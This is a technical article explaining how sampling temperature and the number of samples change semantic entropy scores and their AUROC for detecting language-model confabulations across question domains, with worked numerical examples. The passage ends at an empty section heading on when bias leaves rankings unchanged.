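# How sampling temperature and the number of samples affect semantic entropy in new domains

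## What semantic entropy measures and which settings it needs

Semantic entropy measures how uncertain a language model is about the answer to a question. The method asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. The entropy is zero if every answer means the same thing, and it rises as the answers spread more evenly over different meanings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) applied it to newer models and more kinds of question.

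Semantic entropy is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulation, a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, in that a different random seed would have produced a different claim. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model may answer KRAS G12C (right) on one try and KRAS G12D (wrong) on the next. Comparing ten answers reveals this inconsistency, which a single answer can't show.

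Anyone applying semantic entropy has to choose the sampling temperature, the number of answers to draw, and which answer to mark right or wrong. Researchers made most of these choices on trivia questions, and the same settings now appear in work on biomedical and mathematical questions. They may not suit those questions, which is a practical problem for anyone who wants to use the score.

### From samples to a number

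A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each next token it computes a raw score $z_i$ for every candidate $i$ and converts the scores into probabilities. The temperature $T$ is a number that divides the raw scores first:

$$P_T(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Sampling at temperature $T=1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and higher temperatures spread it more evenly. At $T=0$ the model always picks the most likely token, so every sample is the same. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) point out in *Generating with Confidence* that measures based on the spread of the samples cannot work in this case.

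The procedure starts by sampling $n$ answers from one model at temperature $T$, using the same prompt each time and varying only the random seed.

The next step is to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" entail each other as answers to "What is the capital of France?", so they share a group. A second model, either a small one trained to recognise entailment or a general-purpose chatbot, makes these judgments, and each new answer either joins an existing group or starts its own. Grouping can also introduce errors. Farquhar and colleagues show a case in which "1998" and "1 October 1998" were put in separate groups, which made the model look unsure of a date it had given consistently. Such errors are separate from the effects of temperature and the number of samples, so a comparison of settings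 has to hold the grouping method fixed.

Then each group needs a probability. In principle it is the total probability of every sentence $s$ that carries the meaning $c$, given the question $x$:

$$P(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}P(s\mid x)$$

The last step is the entropy of those probabilities, with natural logarithms:

$$SE(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,\log P(c\mid x)$$

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the grouping with a model that answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" at probability 0.5, "Rome" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1. All three answers mean different things, so grouping them by meaning changes nothing, and the entropy is 0.347 + 0.367 + 0.230, or about 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome" at the same probability, the entropy over exact wordings is still 0.94. But "Paris" and "It's Paris" now form one group with probability 0.9, and "London" forms another with probability 0.1, so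 the entropy over meanings is 0.095 + 0.230, or about 0.33.

Nobody can sum over every possible sentence, so semantic entropy has to be estimated from the sampled answers. Farquhar and colleagues add up the probabilities the model gave to the sampled answers in each group, then rescale the sums to total one. They use an average probability per token for each answer, because otherwise a long sentence would count as improbable merely for being long.

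Many commercial models do not reveal token probabilities at all, and for these there is discrete semantic entropy. It estimates each meaning's probability by its share of the samples. With $k$ groups, of which group $i$ contains $n_i$ answers,

$$DSE(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{n_i}{n}\,\log\frac{n_i}{n}$$

If seven answers out of ten mean Paris, two mean Rome and one means London, the discrete semantic entropy is 0.80. Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version performs about as well as the one that uses probabilities. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found that the two versions track each other closely on average.

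The original 2023 estimator was a plain average of the groups' negative log-probabilities. The 2024 *Nature* article instead weighted each term by its probability. OATML, the Oxford group behind both papers, reports in its blog post on the article that this change gave much better results in practice. So "semantic entropy" values reported for the same model at the same temperature can come from different calculations.

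*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) distinguishes semantic entropy, which is a property of the distribution the answers are sampled from, from the formulas that estimate it using a few samples. Temperature changes that distribution, so it can change the semantic entropy itself, while the number of samples affects only the estimate.

### How researchers grade the score

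The usual metric is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect uncertainty score has an AUROC of 1, and a random one has an AUROC of 0.5. Kuhn and colleagues swap "correct" and "incorrect" in this definition, which must be a slip, since a good uncertainty score would then have an AUROC below 0.5.

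In an example with four questions, the model gets A and B wrong and C and D right. The semantic entropies are 1.2 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.5 for C and 0 for D. A has higher entropy than both C and D, and B has higher entropy than D but not C. The wrong answer therefore has the higher entropy in three of the four pairs of wrong and right answers, so AUROC is 0.75. If B also scored 0, it would tie with D, which counts as half a pair, and AUROC would be 0.625. Ties are common with the discrete version because the entropy is exactly zero whenever all ten answers agree.

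AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling all four scores leaves it at 0.75, but raising B alone from 0.3 to 0.6 increases it to 1, because B now scores higher than C. A change of temperature can therefore shift every score in a dataset without changing AUROC, as long as no wrong answer changes places with a right one.

A deployed system typically declines to answer when the score is above a cutoff, so its behavior can change even when AUROC stays the same. With a cutoff of 0.4, the system in the example would decline A and C. After the doubling, it would also decline B.

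Computing AUROC requires a graded answer to each question, a single answer marked right or wrong, which is often not one of the samples used to measure uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers at temperature 1 to measure uncertainty and a separate one at 0.1 to represent the model's best attempt. With this protocol, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and dataset, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. Kuhn and colleagues had earlier reported 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA with a 30-billion-parameter model. These results are good for a method that needs no training examples, but still well below the maximum of 1.

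### The kinds of question

Domain shift is a change in the kind of question between the data on which someone chose the settings and the data on which they use them. A handful of public datasets supply most of the evidence:

- TriviaQA: trivia questions, which the model usually answers without any supporting text.
- CoQA: questions from a conversation about a passage, with the passage in front of the model.
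- Natural Questions: real queries to Google Search. A variant called NQ-Open keeps the ones that are answerable without a source text.
- SQuAD: reading-comprehension questions about passages from Wikipedia. Version 2.0 adds questions that deliberately have no answer.
- HotpotQA: questions that require joining several facts, with some context supplied.
- BioASQ: biomedical questions from an annual challenge, with anywhere from 1 to 15 reference answers each.
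- SVAMP: arithmetic word problems at elementary-school level.

Knowing which dataset a study used is not always enough to know what the task was. SQuAD was designed to test reading comprehension, but Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages because models that had them answered too many questions correctly for a study of confabulation. Without the passages, SQuAD in effect tests general knowledge.

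The *Nature* article claims that semantic entropy "robustly generalizes to new tasks not seen before." It bases this on a comparison with a classifier trained on the model's internal states to predict whether an answer is correct. That classifier got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy has the advantage of not needing such a classifier, which leaves the grouping step and the settings as the parts that carry over to a new domain and could cause trouble there. The article's single protocol does well on average over five datasets, but this doesn't show whether another temperature would have done better on any one of them.

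### Settings as hidden parameters

A more honest notation for the score would be

$$SE(x;\,T,\,n,\,\text{other settings})$$

The other settings include top-p, which restricts sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and top-k, which restricts it to the $k$ most likely tokens. The prompt, the answer length it specifies and the estimator are also settings.

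A setting becomes a hidden parameter when the score depends on it but the report omits it, which makes the score look like a property of the model or the question alone. Similarly, "water boils at 100 °C" omits air pressure, which is harmless at sea level but misleading high in the Andes, where water boils at a lower temperature.

Temperature can change semantic entropy substantially. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at $T=1$. The exact semantic entropy is 0.50. At $T=0.5$, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and the entropy drops to 0.22. The model and the question are the same in both cases, so a reported semantic entropy is incomplete without the temperature.

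The number of samples, $n$, affects the estimate of semantic entropy but not the quantity being estimated. A discrete score can never exceed $\log n$, which is 1.61 for five samples and 2.30 for ten, so a score of 1.8 is possible with ten samples but not with five. As $n$ grows, the estimate converges to the entropy of the distribution that the answers come from. Temperature, top-p and top-k help define that distribution, so a researcher would still have to choose them even with unlimited samples.

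Experimenters who rely on default settings can also vary the temperature without realising it. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025), a catalogue of bad habits in software that calls language models, includes leaving the temperature unset, because defaults differ between providers and may change over time, which can alter a program's behaviour with no change to its code. The same problem can affect research code. Lin and colleagues ran every model on its default settings. For most of their models the default was temperature 1 with no top-p restriction, but for LLaMA 2 it was 0.6 with top-p at 0.9, so comparing LLaMA 2 with its predecessor in that study also means comparing two temperatures.

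The published settings vary a good deal.

| Work | Samples per question | Sampling temperature | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | 10 | 0.5 gave the best AUROC on TriviaQA and CoQA | Graded answer from beam search, which tracks several likely continuations at once |
| Farquhar and colleagues | 10 | 1.0 | Top-p 0.9, top-k 50; graded answer at 0.1 |
| Lin and colleagues | 20 | Model default (1.0; 0.6 for LLaMA 2) | Grades the sampled answers themselves |
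| McCabe and colleagues | 10 | 1.0 | 100 samples as the reference value; graded answer at 0.1 |

*The First Token Knows* (2026), a related paper on detecting hallucinations, used ten samples at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95.

Ten samples seems to be the consensus, and some evidence supports it. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 on CoQA and saw no significant gain past ten. OATML writes in its blog post that "5 or so is plenty." McCabe and colleagues describe ten as typical but report that the discrete score is too low on average at that number. These positions are compatible because an estimate can be too low for every question and still rank the questions usefully.

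There is no such agreement on temperature, even between two papers that share three authors. In 2023 Kuhn and colleagues wrote that the sampling temperature and method can significantly affect performance, and found 0.5 best. In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1.0 and did not find the method "particularly sensitive to details of the sampling scheme." Both statements may be accurate for their own experiments. Between the two papers the group changed the estimator, moved from short answers to full sentences, switched to newer models and, according to OATML, fixed token-handling bugs that had made the earlier results much worse. Any of these changes could have affected how much temperature matters, but we can't tell which did from the two papers.

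Later papers have mostly sided with the 2023 view. *Monte Carlo Temperature* (Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues, 2025) calls the effect of the chosen temperature "understudied" and concludes that it is fundamental to the quality of uncertainty estimates. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues) finds that fixed-temperature rules of thumb give confidence values that are badly calibrated and poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both papers also propose a remedy, so they had a reason to look for a problem, but no paper in this group that studied temperature directly concluded that it hardly matters.

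### Two claims about the score

People often claim both that semantic entropy predicts errors and that it measures the model's uncertainty. The first claim means that the model is more likely to give wrong answers to questions with high scores. Farquhar and colleagues go from the first claim to the second when they write that success at detecting errors suggests language models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than earlier work had argued.

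AUROC directly tests the first claim, that semantic entropy predicts errors, and the evidence for it is solid. It tests the second claim, that semantic entropy measures uncertainty, only indirectly, because a model can be certain of a wrong answer or vary between right ones. A model that learned a common misconception will repeat it in every sample. Its semantic entropy is zero, which correctly reflects its uncertainty, but AUROC counts the case as a failure. A question may also have several right answers. Lin and colleagues give the example of when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl, as of 2023. The game was played in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so a model that alternates between the two years has nonzero semantic entropy but is never wrong. McCabe and colleagues built a small set of 131 questions to cover such cases, with up to 722 acceptable answers to a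 single question, and they describe scores of this family as indicators of semantic diversity.

A score might also predict errors because it tracks something that goes along with them, such as how obscure the question is, without measuring the model's uncertainty. The choice of settings makes it even harder to infer from a high AUROC that the score measures uncertainty. If a researcher picks the temperature that gives the highest AUROC, that result is partly a product of the search, and the scores describe the model as sampled at that temperature. At 0.5, the samples come from a sharper distribution than the model's own distribution at temperature 1.

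## How temperature changes which questions look uncertain

Changing the temperature affects AUROC only if it changes how the questions rank by semantic entropy. It can make the more uncertain of two questions look like the more certain one, depending largely on how the model spreads probability over its unlikely answers.

### One-token answers

Suppose every possible answer is a single token, and write $p_i$ for the probability of answer $i$ at $T=1$. At temperature $T$, its probability is proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, where $z_i$ is its raw score. Now $e^{z_i}=Zp_i$, where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{z_j}$ over all the tokens, and so $e^{z_i/T}=Z^{1/T}p_i^{1/T}$. The factor $Z^{1/T}$ is the same for every answer, so it cancels:

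$$P_T(i)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one, so the ratio between any two answers changes from $p_i/p_j$ to $(p_i/p_j)^{1/T}$. At $T=0.5$ the exponent is 2, so an answer 1.5 times as likely as its rival becomes 2.25 times as likely, and one 80 times as likely becomes 6,400 times as likely. Lowering the temperature therefore has little effect on close rivals but nearly eliminates rare answers.

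Now take two questions, A and B, whose possible answers all differ in meaning. For A, the model has two answers, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. For B, it has one answer at 0.8 and twenty others at 0.01 each. Their exact entropies at several temperatures are:

| Temperature | Entropy of A | Entropy of B | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.03 | A |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.27 | A |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.10 | B |
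| 1.5 | 0.68 | 2.25 | B |

At $T=1$, B looks more uncertain, and its twenty rare answers account for 0.92 of its 1.10. At $T=0.5$ those twenty answers together have a probability of 0.3% instead of 20%, and B looks almost certain. A has hardly moved, since its probabilities only go from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.69 and 0.31. The order reverses at a temperature of about 0.86. (Ten samples would estimate these entropies only roughly, and a top-p cutoff would remove some of B's rare answers.)

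If the model gets A wrong and B right, semantic entropy ranks the pair correctly at temperature 0.5 and incorrectly at 1. If it gets A right and B wrong, 1 is the better temperature. The better temperature therefore depends on whether the model's errors fall on questions like A or on questions like B, so we can't work it out from the formula.

B is the more sensitive of the two because its answers differ so much in probability. For one-token answers with different meanings, the rate at which entropy rises with temperature is

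$$\frac{dH}{dT}=\frac{1}{T}\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\log P_T\big)$$

where the variance is taken over the answers, weighted by their probabilities. At $T=1$ this is 0.04 for A and 3.07 for B. At very high temperatures all answers become equally likely, and the entropy approaches the logarithm of how many there are, which is 0.69 for A and 3.04 for B. At very low temperatures almost nothing matters except how close the second answer comes to the first. A hot sampler thus gives a score that mostly reflects the number of things the model might conceivably say, and a cool one gives a score that mostly reflects whether the leading answer has a serious competitor.

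A reversal like this can't happen if every question has just two possible answers. Let $o$ be the odds of the likelier answer over the other at temperature 1. At temperature $T$, the odds become $o^{1/T}$, so a question with higher odds than another at one temperature has higher odds at every temperature. With two answers, higher odds mean lower entropy, so the order of the questions never changes. A reversal needs at least one question with three or more possible answers. The order reverses in the A and B example because one question has a long tail of rare answers and the other has none.

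The guarantee also assumes that each meaning has only one wording. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between two meanings but has one way to express the first and ten equally likely ways to express the second. At $T=1$ each meaning has a probability of 0.5, and the entropy is 0.69. At $T=0.5$ the single wording has a weight of $0.5^2=0.25$, while the ten wordings together have $10\times0.05^2=0.025$. The meanings now have probabilities of 0.91 and 0.09, and the entropy is 0.30. Grouping the answers by meaning can't undo this change because the grouping happens after sampling.

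### Longer answers

Most answers run to several tokens, and the power rule does not hold for them as wholes. The model applies the temperature at every token, so the probability of an answer $s$ with tokens $s_1, s_2, \dots$ is

$$P_T(s)=\prod_t \frac{p(s_t\mid s_{<t})^{1/T}}{\sum_v p(v\mid s_{<t})^{1/T}}$$

Here $s_{<t}$ stands for the question and the tokens already written, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The numerators multiply to $p(s)^{1/T}$, as before. But the denominators depend on what the model has already written, so they differ between answers and no longer cancel.

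Suppose a model has to name a French town. It either produces the token "Lyon" with probability 0.4 and stops, or starts with "Saint" with probability 0.6 and then picks evenly among "-Étienne", "-Denis", "-Malo" and "-Nazaire", treated here as single tokens. Lyon is the most probable answer at 0.4, and each Saint town has 0.15. Temperature acts on each token choice, so $T=0.5$ sharpens the first choice in favour of "Saint" and leaves the even choice among the four towns unchanged. Lyon falls to 0.31 and each Saint town rises to 0.17. If temperature acted on whole answers instead, Lyon would rise to 0.64.

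Lowering the temperature from $T=1$ to $T=0.5$ raises the semantic entropy from 1.50 to 1.58, which is impossible when each answer is a single token with a different meaning. This example is contrived, and lower temperatures will usually reduce the entropy. But it shows that the probabilities of the different meanings at one temperature aren't enough to calculate the semantic entropy of long answers at another. That requires the model's probabilities for each token, or a new set of samples.

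### Why a new domain can change the order

Reversals should be fairly unlikely in a dataset where most questions have similarly shaped answer distributions. The risk increases when the shapes differ, as they plausibly do between different kinds of question. A yes-or-no question has two main answers. A question about a dosage has one right value and many possible wrong ones, while a question about which of two similar proteins a drug targets may have two likely answers and few others.

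The same model's answers vary in meaning more on some datasets than on others. Kuhn and colleagues counted the distinct meanings among ten samples per question from a 30-billion-parameter model. On TriviaQA, the average was 1.89 for questions the model answered correctly and 3.89 for those it got wrong. On CoQA, where the model has a passage to read, the averages were 1.27 and 1.77, so its samples disagreed less, on average, when it was wrong on CoQA than when it was right on TriviaQA.

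Disagreement among samples can also mean different things in different datasets. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of detecting false answers on seven datasets, several of them financial. One of the seven, AmbigQA, consists of ambiguous questions. When asked how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, for example, it accepts 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model whose samples are spread over these numbers is not making a mistake. In the finance questions, however, a typical error gives the right day and month but the wrong year. A temperature that brings out more alternatives might reveal the finance error, but it would only add noise on the juror question.

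### The case for 0.5

The recommendation of 0.5 comes from an experiment in which Kuhn and colleagues varied the temperature on TriviaQA, using OPT, a family of open models that Meta released in 2022. As the temperature rose, the samples became more diverse and the answers less accurate. The AUROC of the uncertainty score was highest at an intermediate temperature, 0.5, both for semantic entropy and for an entropy that ignores meaning but corrects for answer length.

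Their explanation is that the two effects compete. More diverse samples cover more of the possible meanings, while more accurate models tend to be better at estimating their own uncertainty. This is plausible, but they measure diversity by how many words the samples share in the same order, so part of the measured rise in diversity could come from new wordings of the same meanings. The example of A and B suggests another explanation, that a temperature of 0.5 suppresses rare answers but still lets close rivals appear in the samples. This would produce the same peak if the model's errors were mostly on questions with close rivals. The experiment's results don't show which explanation is right.

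It is also unclear how much a temperature of 0.5 improved AUROC, because Kuhn and colleagues plotted the values but did not tabulate them. In a related comparison, they report an AUROC of 0.758 for ordinary sampling and 0.735 for a form of beam search that concentrates on likely sequences. The beam search's diversity of 0.258, about half the 0.490 of ordinary sampling, matched the diversity at the lowest temperature in their CoQA experiment. Setting the temperature too low may therefore reduce AUROC by about 0.02, although beam search differs from low-temperature sampling in other ways.

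The results on CoQA were nearly the same, with the best AUROC again at a temperature of 0.5. The paper's appendix concludes that this setting "may generalize well" because CoQA is a significantly harder problem with lower accuracy. But the main text calls TriviaQA the harder one and reports an accuracy of 50.6% on it, compared with 82.3% on CoQA. The results still support the conclusion, though less strongly, because the best temperature was the same on two datasets that differ a lot in difficulty and format. However, both consist of general questions with short answers, and the models came from a single family. Cecere and colleagues later studied the same issue on four datasets.

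On CoQA, however, semantic entropy performed worse at high temperatures than the entropy that ignores meaning. To find out why, Kuhn and colleagues checked 100 grouping decisions by hand at $T=1.5$. Many of the answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and the grouping model was correct only 61% of the time, compared with more than 92% at lower temperatures.

Grouping errors can therefore change with temperature even when the grouping method stays the same. Part of the decline in AUROC above temperature 1 comes from the grouping model's errors on incoherent text, which have little to do with the language model's uncertainty. Newer models may stay coherent at higher temperatures than OPT did, so their AUROC may not start to decline until a higher temperature.

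In some early results from Lin and colleagues, semantic entropy worked better with a model sampled at a lower temperature, but the models also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of temperature. The default temperature was 0.6 for LLaMA 2 and 1 for LLaMA and OPT. Lin and colleagues measured the average accuracy of the remaining answers as a system rejects more and more of the most uncertain ones. With LLaMA on TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 79.15, compared with 61.18 for random rejection and 87.03 for perfect rejection, so it achieved 70% of the possible gain over random rejection. With LLaMA 2, it achieved 88%.

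The lower temperature may not be the reason, since OPT also achieved 88% on TriviaQA at a temperature of 1. On CoQA, semantic entropy did worse with LLaMA 2 than with LLaMA (58% of the possible gain against 69%). The effect of temperature can't be separated from the other differences between the models and LLaMA 2's additional top-p restriction.

### When all the samples agree

All ten samples agree more often at lower temperatures, which gives a discrete score of zero. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and the only other answer 0.1, ten samples at $T=1$ all agree about 35% of the time. At $T=0.5$, the probabilities become 0.988 and 0.012, and all ten agree about 88% of the time.

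A zero is the ideal score for a right answer and the worst possible score for a wrong one. Let $w$ be the share of wrongly answered questions that score zero and $r$ the share of correctly answered ones that do. In the best case, every wrong answer with a positive score ranks above every right answer. The wrong answers at zero tie with the right answers at zero, earning half a point for each such pair, and lose to all the others. So

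$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le (1-w)+\frac{wr}{2}\le 1-\frac{w}{2}$$

No ranking of the other questions can raise AUROC above this ceiling. Using a default temperature of 1, Pawar and colleagues found that the share of wrong answers whose samples all fell into one group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on a set of financial summaries. The 99% share puts the ceiling at 0.505, and they measured an AUROC of 0.504 with GPT-4.1-mini. On AmbigQA, the ceiling is about 0.81 but they measured 0.63, so ties explain only some of the shortfall there.

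Some of these zeros occur even though the model's answers differ. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) instead of testing whether they entail each other. Two amounts that differ in one digit have very similar embeddings and can end up in the same group. On a task of reading handwritten cheques with GPT-5.4, the standard discrete score had an AUROC of 0.500, which is chance. A score that used the degrees of similarity directly, without forming groups, reached 0.774 on the same samples. The grouping had erased useful differences between the samples, so changing how they are scored would address the problem more directly than raising the temperature.

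Still, some wrong answers are consistent. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that a model makes confidently even though it can answer the question. They used Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and versions of each trained to follow instructions. They selected the TriviaQA and Natural Questions items that a model got right in all six attempts, one greedy (always taking the most likely token) and five at a temperature of 0.5. Then they asked the same questions with 56 ordinary-sounding prompts and collected the wrong answers.

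These errors counted as certain if their measured uncertainty fell below the cutoff that best separated wrong answers from an equal number of right ones. Using semantic entropy with samples at $T=1$, 11.2% of the base Mistral model's errors on TriviaQA counted as certain, compared with 22.8% for its instruction-following version. On Natural Questions, the figures were 20.0% and 31.2%.

Simhi and colleagues repeated the analysis at a temperature of 0.5, where more errors might be expected to look certain, but they describe the results only as "similar". Temperature could still matter in a deployed system. If they refitted the cutoff to the new scores, it would have moved down with the entropies, and the share of errors that looked certain could have stayed about the same. A system with a fixed cutoff would let more errors through whenever a lower temperature brought their scores below it.

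The same experiments suggest that a temperature chosen for OPT, which was not trained to follow instructions, may be too low for a chatbot. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-following version's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9. When a model's answers are already this concentrated, halving the temperature may leave hardly any disagreement to measure.

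The most recent temperature comparison, by Pawar and colleagues in September 2026, tested temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2. As the temperature rose, the share of HotpotQA questions whose samples formed a single group fell from 0.89 to 0.79. Higher temperatures generally reduced this share on other datasets too but did not consistently improve error detection.

The clearest figures are for a detector called Stacked, a classifier trained on labelled answers that combines semantic scores with token probabilities. On HotpotQA, its AUROC was 0.634 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.706 at 1.2, the best of the five temperatures. On AmbigQA, its AUROC was highest at 0.5, at 0.700, and fell to 0.461 at 1.2, which is worse than guessing. These figures don't show how semantic entropy alone would perform, because the classifier also uses other information and learns how to weigh it.

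These results are also noisy. Each of the two datasets has only about 200 questions, and regenerating GPT-4.1-mini's answers moved the AUROC of one version of the classifier from 0.597 to 0.653 on HotpotQA, which is most of the difference between the two temperatures. On AmbigQA, regenerating the answers moved it from 0.533 to 0.448. The drop on AmbigQA between temperatures 0.5 and 1.2 is much larger than that and harder to attribute to noise, but the preference for 1.2 on HotpotQA could be partly chance.

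Having fewer zeros need not help, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose the positive scores contain no information, so that only the difference between zero and non-zero matters. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1+r-w}{2}$$

If 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones score zero, AUROC is 0.65. If a higher temperature lowers both shares by 20 points, to 70% and 40%, AUROC is still 0.65. It improves only if the share of wrong answers scoring zero falls by more than the share of right ones. On HotpotQA, the share scoring zero fell from 0.89 to 0.79, but that figure combines right and wrong answers, so it can't show which share fell more. On AmbigQA, the share of single-group questions was highest at temperature 0.5, where the classifier also did best. One would expect this if much of the extra disagreement at other temperatures came from questions with several acceptable answers.

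How much the zeros matter also depends on the estimator. When all the sampled answers fall into one group, the discrete estimator and Farquhar and colleagues' rescaled version both give zero. The 2023 estimator does not rescale, so it gives the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the sampled answers, which still varies between questions.

On the CoQA questions that Kuhn and colleagues' model answered correctly, the samples formed an average of 1.27 groups, so at least 73% of these questions must have had a single group. A simple count of groups gives all of those single-group questions the same score, and it had an AUROC of 0.66, against 0.77 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy can still separate questions when the samples all agree, and 0.5 was the best temperature they found for it. The discrete version can't separate such questions, so someone who uses it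 with a commercial chatbot may need a higher temperature to get any ranking at all among questions on which the samples seldom disagree.

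## How the number of samples changes the estimate

Even at a fixed temperature, the discrete estimate is too low on average with five or ten samples. The shortfall varies from question to question, and it can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two questions.

### Why the estimate is too low

A meaning that never appears in the samples adds nothing to the discrete estimate, and its probability goes to the meanings that do appear. The samples therefore tend to be more concentrated than the distribution they came from. A meaning that has probability 0.1 is absent from ten samples about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$) and from five samples about 59% of the time.

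Samples can miss some meanings even when a question has few possible answers. McCabe and colleagues consider meanings whose probabilities follow Zipf's law, so that the second most likely meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on. If a question has five such meanings, ten samples miss one of them on average.

The estimate would be too low on average even if every meaning appeared in the samples. Question A from the previous section has two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and an entropy of 0.673. If ten samples split 7–3, the estimate is 0.611, which is 0.062 too low. If they split 5–5, it is 0.693, which is only 0.020 too high. These errors don't cancel because entropy changes less as the split gets closer to even. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) gives a general proof that the average estimate never exceeds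 the true entropy.

The same paper derives the approximate size of the error. In $n$ samples, the share of a meaning with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The function $-p\log p$ has second derivative $-1/p$. Half the product of the two is the average error in that meaning's contribution, to second order, and adding up over $K$ meanings gives

$$\text{bias}\approx-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1-p_k}{2n}=-\frac{K-1}{2n}$$

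For question A, the formula predicts a shortfall of 0.10 with five samples and 0.05 with ten, close to the exact values of 0.12 and 0.05. For question B, which has one answer with probability 0.8 and twenty with probability 0.01 each, it predicts shortfalls of 2.0 and 1.0. The first is impossible, because the shortfall can't exceed B's entropy of 1.10. The exact shortfalls are 0.63 and 0.48.

The formula fails for B because it assumes that each share stays close to the true probability. In ten samples, an answer with probability 0.01 almost always has a share of 0 or 0.1, which is ten times its probability. In general, the number of samples has to be much larger than the number of meanings. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) cites a result that the worst-case error never shrinks to zero if the number of samples grows only in proportion to the number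 of categories.

That result also applies to the obvious remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, which adds $(K-1)/2n$ to the estimate. The correction assumes that $K$, the number of categories, is known and finite. Nobody knows how many meanings a model might produce, so people usually substitute the number observed, as *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) explains. Ten samples from B contain 2.9 of its 21 meanings on average, so this version adds only 0.10 to an estimate that is 0.48 too low.

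Using the full number of categories can instead overcorrect. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied the correction to mutual information, a related quantity that can't be negative. Where data were sparse, the corrected values fell as low as −3.2 bits.

### How the sample budget can reverse two questions

The expected value of the discrete estimate can be calculated exactly for A and B at temperature 1:

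| Samples | A | B | Higher on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.47 | A |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.62 | Nearly equal |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.75 | B |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.98 | B |
| Unlimited | 0.67 | 1.10 | B |

The model, the questions and the temperature are the same in every row. The estimate for A reaches its final value after few samples because A has only two answers. B's entropy comes mostly from its rare answers, and a small sample contains few of them.

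More samples bring the estimate closer to the exact entropy, but this improves error detection only if the exact entropy predicts errors better than the estimate from fewer samples does. Using twenty samples instead of five helps to rank A and B correctly if the model gets only B wrong, but makes the ranking worse if it gets only A wrong.

Taking few samples has somewhat the same effect as using a low temperature, since both make rare answers less likely to appear. With exact entropies, the ranking of A and B reverses at a temperature of about 0.86. With average estimates, it reverses at about 1.00 for ten samples and about 1.05 for five. A temperature that gives the best AUROC with ten samples may therefore not be the best with five or fifty.

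The shortfall can also grow as the temperature rises. At a temperature of 1.5, B's exact entropy is 2.25, but ten samples give an average estimate of only 1.44. An experiment that raises the temperature and keeps ten samples will understate how much B's entropy has increased.

These are averages, and a single run can come out differently. With five samples each, A scores higher than B in 53% of runs, B scores higher in 29%, and they tie in 17%. With ten samples each, A scores higher in 54%, B scores higher in 45%, and they tie in about 1%. Doubling the number of samples mostly replaces ties with runs where B scores higher.

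With five samples, the discrete score can take only seven values, one for each way the answers can split into groups, from all in one group (0) through 4–1 (0.50) and 3–2 (0.67) up to five separate groups (1.61). In a dataset of several hundred questions, many must therefore have the same score. Ten answers can split in 42 ways, which give 39 different scores because three pairs of splits have equal entropy.

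The ceiling of $\log n$ also makes the estimates for the most uncertain questions more similar. Suppose one question has 50 equally likely meanings and another has 500. Their entropies are 3.91 and 6.21, but ten samples give average estimates of 2.18 and 2.29, just below the ceiling of $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. The second question still has the higher estimate on average, but the gap shrinks from 2.30 to 0.11, and many pairs of runs will tie because all ten answers differ in meaning for both questions.

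### When the bias leaves the ranking alone

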